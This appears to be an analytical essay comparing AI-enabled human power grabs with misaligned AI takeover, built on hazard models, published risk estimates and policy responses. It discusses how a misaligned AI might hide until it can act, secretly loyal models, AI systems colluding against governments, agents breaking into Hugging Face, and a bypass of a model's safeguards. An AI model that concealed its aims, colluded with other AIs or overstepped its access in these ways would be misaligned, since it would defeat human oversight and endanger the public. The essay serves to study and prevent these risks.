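If AI later speeds up consolidation, starting early saves less time than the length of the head start. Suppose consolidation takes twelve years at the ordinary pace, and AI arrives after four years and triples the pace. A leader who starts today has eight years of work left when AI arrives, does it in two years and eight months, and finishes after six years and eight months. A leader who waits for AI finishes after eight years, so the four-year head start saves 16 months.

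A leader who starts early may benefit more from having already weakened the courts and the legislature by the time the AI arrives, because they could otherwise have stopped the government from buying AI that obeys one person.

### The chance that each comes first

Completion times describe only successful attempts, and most years have none. Let *h* be the hazard rate of a completed human seizure of power and *m* the hazard rate of a completed AI takeover. The comparison ends when either event happens.

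Medical researchers often face the same problem, because a patient can leave a study in more than one way. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients, gives the general method. At each moment, multiply the chance that nothing has happened yet by the hazard of the event in question, then add up the results. If both hazards are constant, the chance that human seizure comes first, by time *t*, is

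h/(h+m) × (1 − exp(−(h+m)t))

The second part is the chance that either event has happened by time *t*, and the fraction is human seizure's share of that chance. For an AI takeover, the fraction becomes m/(h+m). Here exp is the exponential function, so exp(−0.5) is about 0.61.

Take h = 0.02 and m = 0.03 a year, purely as an illustration. Over ten years the second part is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. Human seizure gets two fifths of that, about 16 percent, and AI takeover gets three fifths, about 24 percent. The table varies both hazards. (Some rows add up to 101 percent because of rounding.)

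| h per year | m per year | Human seizure first | AI takeover first | Neither in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 16% | 24% | 61% |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 29% | 22% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 18% | 3% | 79% |
| 0.0035 | 0.03 | 3% | 25% | 72% |

With constant hazards, the event with the higher hazard is more likely to come first over any period. Raising one hazard also lowers the chance that the other event comes first. When *m*, the hazard for rogue AI, doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, the chance that human seizure comes first drops from 16 to 14 percent. The hazard of human seizure is unchanged, but AI seizes power first more often.

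The formula gives AI takeover a constant hazard from the first day, which ignores the human head start. Suppose *m* is zero for four years and 0.03 after that, while *h* stays at 0.02. Over ten years, human seizure then has about a 17 percent chance of coming first and AI takeover about 14 percent, so the order reverses. But if *m* rises to 0.05 after the first four years, AI takeover is again more likely to come first, by about 23 percent to 17. At this value of *h*, people have only about an 8 percent chance of seizing power during the head start, so the result still depends heavily on how dangerous AI is after the head start ends.

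The last row of the table uses a guess from Davidson. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over 30 years, and the risk from existing political trends alone at around 2 percent. Those figures are equivalent to constant hazards of about 0.35 and 0.07 percent a year. If the 10 percent already allows for the possibility that AI takes over first, the coup hazard rises to about 0.54 percent a year when *m* is 0.03.

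Davidson probably doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, since the higher figure depends on AI improving quickly. When asked about the next five years, he couldn't rule out AI research being automated in three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI in four, and a seizure of power a year later.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives another published guess. Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, *conditional on avoiding AI takeover*. Because of that condition, the range can't be compared directly with an estimate of the chance of AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 percent, the unconditional range would be 1.4 to 14 percent.

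### Why duration matters separately

A slow attempt gives opponents more time to stop it. If successful resistance arrives at a rate *r* per year, an attempt that lasts *d* years survives with probability exp(−rd). With r = 0.1, the probability of survival is 37 percent for ten years, 74 percent for three years and 95 percent for six months.

Shorter attempts therefore raise *h* even if attempts don't become more frequent. Suppose an attempt begins every twenty years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year. If each attempt takes ten years, the rate of successful attempts is about 0.018 a year. If each takes three years, the rate is 0.037, twice as high.

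Elections are a more predictable obstacle. Suppose a country votes every four years, a leader starts consolidating power just after winning, and each later election has a 30 percent chance of removing the leader. If *r* covers only other kinds of resistance, we can multiply the leader's chance of surviving the elections by the chance of overcoming that other resistance.

| Length of consolidation | Survives other resistance | Elections to survive | Survives both |
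|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 37% | 2 | 18% |
| Three years | 74% | 0 | 74% |
| Six months | 95% | 0 | 95% |

Most of the gain from moving faster comes from finishing in under four years. If the leader can choose when to start, cutting the time from three years to six months avoids no further elections. A leader who can't choose would face an election in three out of four three-year attempts, but in only one out of eight six-month attempts. In the United States, where voters elect a new House of Representatives every two years, a president who started on taking office would face five national elections in ten years and one in three years. Losing the House wouldn't remove the president, but Congress could start to check the president's power again.

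Technology can speed up while elections stay on the same schedule. If technological change were ten times as fast, a four-year term would contain forty years of change at the old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to living through the last century's changes at their normal speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Counting elections also assumes that they can still remove a ruler. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Qureshi that an elite with powerful enough AI might leave elections, laws and the right to strike in place, because none of them would have much effect once large projects no longer needed people.

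More seriously, the resistance formula ignores the extra resistance that fast attempts provoke. At *r* = 0.1, it implies that a twelve-hour coup is almost certain to succeed, yet about half of coups fail. To produce that failure rate in twelve hours, *r* would have to be about 500 a year. A better formula would be *q* × exp(−*rd*), where *q* is the chance of getting through the decisive confrontation. With *r* still at 0.1, a six-month seizure with *q* = 0.5 succeeds 48 percent of the time, while a three-year one that avoids open confrontation, with *q* = 0.9, succeeds 67 percent (before counting elections). Speed helps only if it doesn't alarm people into resisting, or if machines have replaced the people who would resist.

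The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. If it needed ten years to gain control in full view of its opponents, its chance of success would be 37 percent at r = 0.1. If it could hide for nine of those years and faced resistance only in the last, its chance would be 90 percent, the same as if it had needed only one year in full view.

### One cause behind both dangers

Faster AI progress would probably raise both *h* and *m*, but the calculations so far treat them as unrelated. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely. With slow progress, *h* = 0.01 and *m* = 0. With fast progress, *h* = 0.03 and *m* = 0.06. The averages are 0.02 and 0.03, as in the first example, but the results differ.

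| | Human seizure first | AI takeover first | Neither in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow world | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Fast world | 20% | 40% | 41% |
| Average of the two worlds | 15% | 20% | 66% |
| Formula with average hazards | 16% | 24% | 61% |

Using the average hazards overstates the chance that something goes wrong, because it spreads the danger evenly across worlds when most of it is in the fast one. It also hides the more useful fact that the event likely to come first differs between worlds. Someone who had assumed slow progress and then learns that it is fast should raise both estimates and, in this example, switch from expecting human seizure first to expecting AI takeover first.

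Independence matters even more for questions about prevention. If an AI takeover were impossible, *h* = 0.02 would give an 18 percent chance (1 − exp(−0.2)) of human seizure within ten years. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, a paper on medical statistics, warns that this kind of figure is valid only if the competing events are independent, which they often aren't. They almost certainly aren't independent here, because making AI reliably obedient would remove most of *m* but could also make AI a better tool for a ruler and so change *h*.

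### Does helping a person come before acting alone?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will become capable enough to help people seize power before it becomes capable enough to seize power for itself, because a takeover must be easier when the AI systems are helping willing people who already have a good deal of power. For example, a president can order a ministry to install software, while a rogue AI would have to hack its way in or trick somebody into giving it access.

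Davidson makes a similar argument about company executives. A misaligned AI has to work out on its own, without practice, how to pass every test and when to act. An executive who wants a secretly loyal system can have a million AI systems study the problem and train the next one to pass. Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalties would therefore become feasible before AI could scheme successfully for itself. A president with loyal military robots might not need a brilliant AI adviser.

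One objection is that both dangers may begin at the same capability threshold. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names three capabilities, any one of which might be enough for a secretly loyal AI to cause a catastrophe: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. It expects automated research to come first, because an AI that trains its successors can pass its loyalty on to them and wait. But a misaligned AI could pass on its own aim in the same way, so by this measure there might be hardly any time between the two dangers.

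The human route also needs AI that is actually loyal. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check which goals an AI has. The project admits that these assumptions are in tension. If developers can't give AI the goals they intend, a system capable of running a coup for somebody might also be capable of keeping the power for itself, in which case the two thresholds are the same.

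The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no consensus on which combination of capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, so nobody can currently measure how far today's systems are from being able to do so. The report also noted that some of these capabilities, such as the ability to develop AI, could lead to others.

Even a large gap in capability might close quickly. Suppose AI that could take over alone is three years of progress, at recent rates, beyond AI that could help a person take over. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance to a sudden acceleration that would compress those three years of progress into four months, too little time for most armies to install new weapons.

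So a human seizure that becomes possible first doesn't necessarily finish first. It does so only if

human deployment + human execution < gap + AI deployment + AI execution

In the first table of this section, the left side is five years and the right side is four, made up of a one-year gap, one year of deployment and two years of execution. The coup would finish first only if the gap were longer than two years.

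Secret loyalties may also be easier to prevent than misalignment. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts only about 25 people worth treating as high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and company leaders, so auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. They couldn't list misaligned aims in advance in the same way. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. If governments and companies took such precautions, *h* could stay low for years after secret loyalties became technically possible.

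The case for an earlier human threshold is therefore stronger for heads of government than for executives, who would have to hide the loyalty.

### Slow progress, fast progress and one dominant developer

In the slow and fast worlds above, several developers compete. A third scenario has one developer far ahead. The hazards in all three are assumptions chosen to show how the order can change.

| Scenario | h per year | m per year | Human seizure first | AI takeover first | Neither in ten years |
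|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.01 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Fast progress, several developers | 0.03 | 0.06 | 20% | 40% | 41% |
| Fast progress, one dominant developer | 0.06 | 0.06 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

If progress is slow, AI capable of a takeover doesn't arrive within the decade, so only people could complete one in that time. They would mostly use familiar methods, with somewhat better surveillance and cheaper paperwork. The total risk is low because a consolidation that takes ten years still has to survive elections and courts. After the decade, *m* might start to rise, but the country would have had more time to prepare.

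Fast AI progress brings both risks sooner, so which comes first depends mostly on deployment. AI companies will probably deploy new systems sooner than armies do, which is why *m* has the higher value here. A higher *h* would be justified if you expect armies to automate quickly, perhaps because of a conflict between the United States and China, or if a president has already gone far in weakening the other branches of government.

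A dominant developer changes the odds mainly because other developers' models are no longer available as a check. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties in different companies' models are uncorrelated, because one conspirator is unlikely to get into every company. With several developers, a government could have the models check one another's work. If each of three models had an independent 5 percent chance of hiding a loyalty to the same person, the chance that all three did would be one in 8,000, compared with one in twenty for a single developer's model.

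Rival models protect less well against misalignment. If alignment is very hard, every company may fail at it, and three misaligned models might all approve the same bad work. Losing the rivals therefore raises *h* more than it raises *m*. A lone leader might even lower *m* by spending more time on safety, since nobody would be close behind. But it might just as easily keep going at full speed.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one company is more likely than not to pull ahead, based on a forecast that progress will keep accelerating. So far, the growing number of groups training near-frontier models is evidence against this. If one company did pull ahead, observers might not be able to tell whether a human power grab or rogue AI had come first. The AI Futures Project notes that an executive seizing power with loyal AI would look basically the same from the outside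 as an AI using the executive and planning to turn on them later.

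## How each danger makes the other more or less likely

A person's attempt to seize power with AI could end with the AI in control, and some measures against one danger make the other worse.

### When a plotter has to trust the AI

A coup attempt could give a misaligned AI an opportunity to take power that it would otherwise lack. An AI company that worries about a model can ask its engineers, outside testers and the government to examine it, but someone plotting a coup can't ask most of these people because they would oppose the plot. The plotter has to let AI systems check one another, connect them to weapons and government networks, and remove the officials who could switch them off.

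If the AI helps the plotter win and keeps obeying afterwards, that is some evidence that developers had largely solved misalignment and that an AI takeover was never very likely. The evidence is weak at first, because a misaligned system might keep a human leader in place for years. Soldiers would not take orders from a computer program, and foreign governments would not deal with one.

Solving misalignment would also give plotters one less reason to hesitate. Capozza argues that plotters wait for good odds, which suggests that more reliable AI would lead to more attempts. Hypothetically, if half of all attempts overthrow the government and more obedient AI makes attempts twice as common, successful overthrows would also become twice as common.

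| | 80% chance that AI obeys its operator | 95% chance that AI obeys its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts a coup | 10% | 20% |
| The plotter ends up in control | 4% | 9.5% |
| The plotter's AI ends up in control | 1% | 0.5% |
| AI takes power without a plotter | 10% | 2.5% |
| Total chance of a seizure | 15% | 12.5% |

In this example, better alignment lowers the total risk but more than doubles the chance that a person seizes power. If the chance of an attempt rose above 25 percent, the total risk would rise too. Nobody knows how strongly plotters would respond to better alignment. AI that reliably refused to help with a coup, instead of obeying whoever operated it, could reduce both dangers.

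### Whether a ruler without checks would make AI safer

A ruler who had defeated the courts and the legislature could decree a delay like Anthropic's for every company in the country. That could end the domestic race, which gives each company a reason to cut corners, but the race with other countries would probably continue.

Such a ruler might also hear too little about what was going wrong. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed dangerous flaws in its design, but the Soviet authorities did not tell the operators at Chernobyl, where a reactor of the same type exploded in 1986. The government was able to modify its other reactors of that type within a few years, but it did so only after a disaster it couldn't hide.

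Pausing would be harder for a ruler who depended on AI to stay in power. A company that withdraws a faulty model loses revenue, but a dictator whose police and army run on that model could be overthrown while engineers repaired it, and so might prefer to leave the fault alone.

Fear of AI can also concentrate power. After a serious incident, a government might demand emergency powers over data centres. A president who suspects an AI company of planning a coup might appoint political allies to supervise it, or rush to get the best systems first. The opposition will see these steps as preparations for a power grab, even if the president sees them as defensive.

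### Losing influence without a seizure

People could lose control of their societies even if no human or AI tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, workers would have less to spend, and governments would depend less on taxes from workers.

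Competition could cause people to lose control to AI without anyone intending it. A company that had a person approve every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Students would have less reason to spend years learning skills they expected AI to take over, so fewer people could take the work back later. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner wanted while the economy as a whole served most people less and less, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough.

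People could stay well off but lose economic influence (*relative* disempowerment), or they could struggle to meet basic needs (*absolute* disempowerment). Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If output triples but labour's share falls to 10 percent, workers receive 30 units, half as much as before. If output grows tenfold with the same 10 percent share, they receive 100 units and are richer than before, but the other 90 percent of output goes to somebody else.

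*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, even without a malicious superintelligence.

Such a loss of influence might not be permanent. To count it as permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki require both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Legal authority alone is not meaningful influence, since a parliament could keep its right to regulate AI long after it had lost any practical ability to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains how people might lose that ability. Once business and war move at AI's speed, people need more AI to keep up, and eventually switching it off would do too much damage, as it would with a power grid.

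The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The expectation of very powerful AI could also cause upheaval before such AI exists, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such upheaval a "social singularity".

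This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that those who resisted would lose to those who didn't. The outcome probably depends on whether people object while they can still manage without the systems. We can learn little about that from the shutdown of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, because the company had released them only three days earlier and few customers can have come to depend on them.

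Gradual disempowerment would also make it easier for a ruler or a rogue AI to seize power deliberately, because AI would already be doing the work that people do now.

### Anger at AI

Resistance to AI could itself bring an autocrat to power. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, an essay for the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, Matthew Botvinick (2026) warns that anger at AI could benefit leaders who would use it for domination. Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic who was writing in a personal capacity, welcomes Americans' new interest in AI safety and wants federal legislation to stop companies from competing by cutting safety. But he thinks much of the debate has turned into indignation at symbols such as data centres and at the people who run AI companies.

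Botvinick writes that the dominant theme of the 2026 midterm campaign was that a few corrupt oligarchs had captured the government and were imposing their will on "real Americans". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist, took up this theme at the same meeting in Washington in September.

*AI populism's warning shots*, by the writer Jasmine Sun, describes how anger at AI has already led to campaigns against data centres and, in April 2026, attacks on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But for Botvinick's fear to come true, this anger would have to help decide an election, the winner would have to want to dominate the country, and that winner would have to take control of AI instead of restricting it. Voters who want less AI might turn against a president who filled the government with it.

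A president could avoid that conflict by promising to take AI away from the oligarchs and put it under state control. The companies might cooperate. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that AI companies and populist politicians share an interest in weakening the institutions that constrain them. But the same anger could produce the safety laws that Botvinick wants. Botvinick works for one of the companies that people are angry at, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

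### Measures against one danger or both

The first four measures in this table help against both dangers. The last four reduce the risk from misaligned AI but can make it easier for a person to seize power.

| Measure | Effect on misaligned AI | Effect on human power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals | Can find an aim that nobody intended | Can find a loyalty that somebody planted |
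| Information security | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Makes it harder to steal a model or tamper with its training |
| Transparency about capabilities and use | Lets outsiders notice dangerous behaviour | Lets outsiders notice that a few people have much better AI |
| Rules against helping with coups | Deny a rogue system the help of other AI | Deny a plotter an AI workforce |
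| One national AI project | Ends the domestic race and leaves one site to protect | Gives its leaders exclusive access |
| Secrecy | Keeps dangerous methods from careless developers | Hides a plot |
| Restricted access | Reduces leaks and careless use | Removes people who might report a plot |
| Emergency powers | Allow a fast shutdown | Let a leader act without courts or legislators |

Audits help only if the auditors are independent. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model could have the company's own AI systems approve that model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. This makes it harder for one person to control everything. But each additional site gives thieves another place to steal a model from, so security has to improve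 as access widens.

Rules against coups need technical enforcement. Companies sometimes train versions of a model that follow any instruction, to test what the model can do. An insider could use such a version to plan a coup, and a hacker could steal it. A company could reduce the risk by training such a version only when a test requires it and deleting it afterwards.

An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it only declines to act, people can overrule or retrain it, but if it fights back, for example by locking officials out of their computers, its mistake becomes a case of rogue AI. Rules that limit systems to declining and openly reporting the order are therefore safer than rules that require them to defend the constitution.

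Restricting access to a powerful model makes a leak less likely, but it also makes a plot among the people with access less likely to be reported. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking the model. The chance of a leak within a year is about 39 percent if 500 people have access and 0.5 percent if five do. Now suppose three of the people with access are plotting, and each of the others has a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting them. Somebody would almost certainly report the plot if 500 people had access, but the chance is only about 4 percent with five.

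A company can avoid much of this trade-off by separating permission to copy a model from permission to see how people use it. A few staff could have access to the weights, while hundreds of employees and outside inspectors read the usage records. The company can similarly limit secrecy, because the public can learn how capable a model is and who uses it without learning how to build it.

### The US controls on model releases

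President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and to choose those partners with the government. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or create rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

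Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also stops more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

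OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites a news report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the voluntary programme was really involuntary.

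The controls could help against misaligned AI by giving government testers early access, which might let them discover that a model was unusually good at hacking, as a rogue system would need to be. But testing a model's hacking ability doesn't show how the model will try to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

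The review would also often come too late. It takes place before release, but by then a company may have used the model internally for months. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. The June export controls took Anthropic's models away from customers within days of their release, but such controls restrict who may use a model. They wouldn't stop a copy that had escaped, and might not stop one still running inside the company.

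Controls on frontier AI models can give the executive power over who uses and releases them. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said in July that the administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election but denies it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

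A 30-day advantage from early access may not matter much when progress is slow. If AI research accelerated as sharply as Davidson thinks possible, it would be equivalent to nine months of progress at recent rates.

Early access gives the government some protection against a coup by a company executive, who could less easily keep a much stronger model secret, but it raises the risk from the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, a related presidential memorandum of 5 June requires AI for national security to be "steerable, and controllable" and to operate lawfully. Steerable systems are less likely to go rogue, but they are also more useful to a president who wants to break the law, unless the legal requirement takes priority.

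Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

Legal commentators make two main criticisms of the order. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it provides the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Congress could address both complaints with a law that bound every major developer and limited what the president could demand of them.

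The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

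Judicial review doesn't have to slow down an emergency shutdown if the review comes afterwards. A law could let the government suspend a model immediately but require a judge's approval within, say, 14 days. In Anthropic's case, the deadline would have been 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls. Officials would have had to explain to a judge why they had restricted Fable 5 for something that, according to Anthropic, weaker models on the market could also do.

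## What the comparison implies for priorities

Legislators who write a law on emergency powers over AI, and engineers who build audits for hidden goals, could spend the same months on something else. Which danger will arrive first should affect how they spend that time only if it changes what people need to do now.

### When an earlier danger is more urgent

Suppose a seizure of power by people is likely in 2030, and preventing it takes a year of legal work. Suppose also that an AI takeover is likely in 2034, and preventing it takes eight years of research. The legal work can wait until 2029, but the research has to start in 2026, so the research is more urgent even though the danger it addresses comes later.

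*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly asks which of a long list of problems could wait until people have aligned superintelligence to help. It singles out problems that arise before then, and opportunities to act that close early. Misalignment can't wait, because people must solve it before they can have aligned superintelligence. Preventing a seizure of power can't wait either if the superintelligence would belong to the person seizing power. Some preventive work also gets harder long before the danger arrives. For example, a legislature can decide more easily whether military robots should obey the law or the president if the army doesn't own any yet and nobody knows which president will command them.

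How long a danger takes to unfold also affects which kind of work is useful. South Korea's legislators were able to stop President Yoon's attempt at martial law because it was still under way when they voted it down, about two and a half hours after it began. A lawsuit or an election campaign takes months to organise, so it might stop a three-year power grab but would be useless against an AI takeover that lasted a week. Money for countering such a fast danger should go into prevention, such as tests before release and limits on what AI systems can access, while for a slow one it makes more sense to keep courts, newspapers and opposition parties strong enough to respond.

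None of this makes the faster danger more important. If it is cheap to prevent, it may need less money than a slow one.

### A later danger that deserves more effort

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. The scale of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. Solvability (or tractability) and neglect together determine how much of the risk one more person or grant would remove. The people who arrive first usually take the easiest projects, so an extra grant tends to achieve more in a neglected field. The harm that a grant averts is therefore

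probability × severity × share of the risk removed

The numbers in this example are invented. Severity is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Earlier danger | Later danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected in | 2029 | 2034 |
| Probability | 8% | 6% |
| Severity | 50 | 100 |
| Share of the risk that $10 million removes now | 1% | 2% |
| Harm averted by spending now | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Harm averted by spending in 2030 instead | 0 | 0.03 |
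| Cost of waiting | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The earlier danger is also more probable, but the next $10 million does three times as much good against the later one. Waiting until 2030 to work on the later danger also does more harm, because much of the useful research would come too late.

The values in the last two rows can change the answer. If $10 million could still remove 1.6 percent of the later danger in 2030, waiting would lose only 0.024. A funder with one grant to make now and another in 2030 should then spend the first on the earlier danger and the second on the later one. The ranking applies only to the next grant, because after enough grants to one field, the other becomes the better choice.

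### How likely people are to seize control

Researchers have published few estimates of the probability that people will use AI to seize lasting control, and all rely heavily on judgement. The most detailed is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter by nonplus (a username) (2026). The essay puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

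Most of that risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8 percent, or roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this lower figure is that the company's own government can notice the company gaining power and step in.

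nonplus gives wide ranges and is open about where the numbers come from. They combine gut estimates of the result with a simple model, and the inputs to the model are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into steps can expose inconsistencies. For example, someone might think a plot has a 50 percent chance of success but, when asked, give each of its four stages a 50 percent chance, which implies about 6 percent. But the model adds no evidence about how likely any stage is.

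The 23 percent figure also can't be compared directly with an unconditional estimate of AI takeover, because it is conditional on superintelligence arriving and alignment being solved, which excludes most of the ways AI could take over. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment has a 50 percent chance of being solved if it does. Nonplus's scenario then has a 30 percent chance, and the chance that it happens and leads to rule by fewer than 25 people is about 7 percent (0.30 × 0.23). The chance that superintelligence arrives without alignment being solved is also 30 percent. If AI takes over in half of those cases, the chance of an AI takeover is 15 percent. This person could accept nonplus's figure and still consider AI takeover about twice as likely as rule by fewer than 25 people.

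The 7 percent would also be too low as a total for human seizures of power. It leaves out rulers who take control with weaker AI, or with badly aligned superintelligence that still obeys them for long enough.

The AI Futures Project gives a 2 to 20 percent chance that a company chief executive uses AI to become dictator, but under a different condition, that there is no AI takeover. Its members would give a higher probability if a group of conspirators counted too. They took their scenario's dates from *AI 2027*, but they think the basic dynamics would be similar if AI progressed at another speed. nonplus's 8 percent for company leaders falls inside the 2 to 20 percent range, but that is weak confirmation because the range is wide and the conditions differ. For example, there could be no AI takeover because nobody builds superintelligence, even if nobody solves alignment.

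The weight to give company leaders depends largely on whether governments can still restrain them. Almost all of the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026) agreed that AI companies are already gaining power relative to the public sector. This trend doesn't show that any company is close to escaping control. That same summer, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, which supports nonplus's view for now.

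### Misalignment first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the same lecture, he gave perhaps 20 percent for the broader outcome that within a year misalignment will stop people in the audience from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral damage. He also said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins 2026) reports the last two figures.

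If Christiano is even roughly right, misalignment should be the first priority on probability and urgency alone. A year is too short to reform a legislature or rebuild a free press, but AI companies could change how they train models within that time. Christiano wants them to stop working on better algorithms immediately.

Another argument doesn't depend on his dates. Many protections against human plotters use AI systems to watch other AI systems, and these protections fail if the watchers are misaligned. Cotra (2026) extends this to countries in *Could a company overpower nations?* If the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments even if their own goals differed, and a balance of power between human rulers would not protect anyone from this.

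Wilkins objects that Christiano's position on the board undermines his warning. But someone who believes the risk is high could reasonably stay to reduce it, and resigning wouldn't make his estimate any more or less accurate. The bigger weakness is that nobody can check the estimate against past cases, and one year without a takeover is only weak evidence against it. Suppose a listener thinks the right figure is either 10 percent or 1 percent, with equal probability. After a year without a takeover, the listener's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 to about 48 percent, because such a year was likely under either figure.

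80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues for working on human power grabs but still ranks AI takeover as the organisation's top problem. It treats the overlap between the two dangers as a reason to take human power grabs seriously as well, because some of what would help a misaligned AI seize power would also help the people controlling an obedient one.

### Seizure by people as comparable and more neglected

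A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration*, by a member of EuroSafeAI, quotes Tom Davidson's comparison of the two scenarios. Both begin with humanity developing superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned, seeks power, and seizes it for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for the group. The arguments for superhuman AI, and for its ability to overpower governments, are the same in both cases. Anyone who already accepts them for AI takeover only has to decide whether a small group is likely to gain control of such AI and want to use it to seize power, as many people in history have wanted to do.

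The case that Davidson and colleagues make for AI-enabled coups also gets stronger, relative to the case for AI takeover, as alignment improves.

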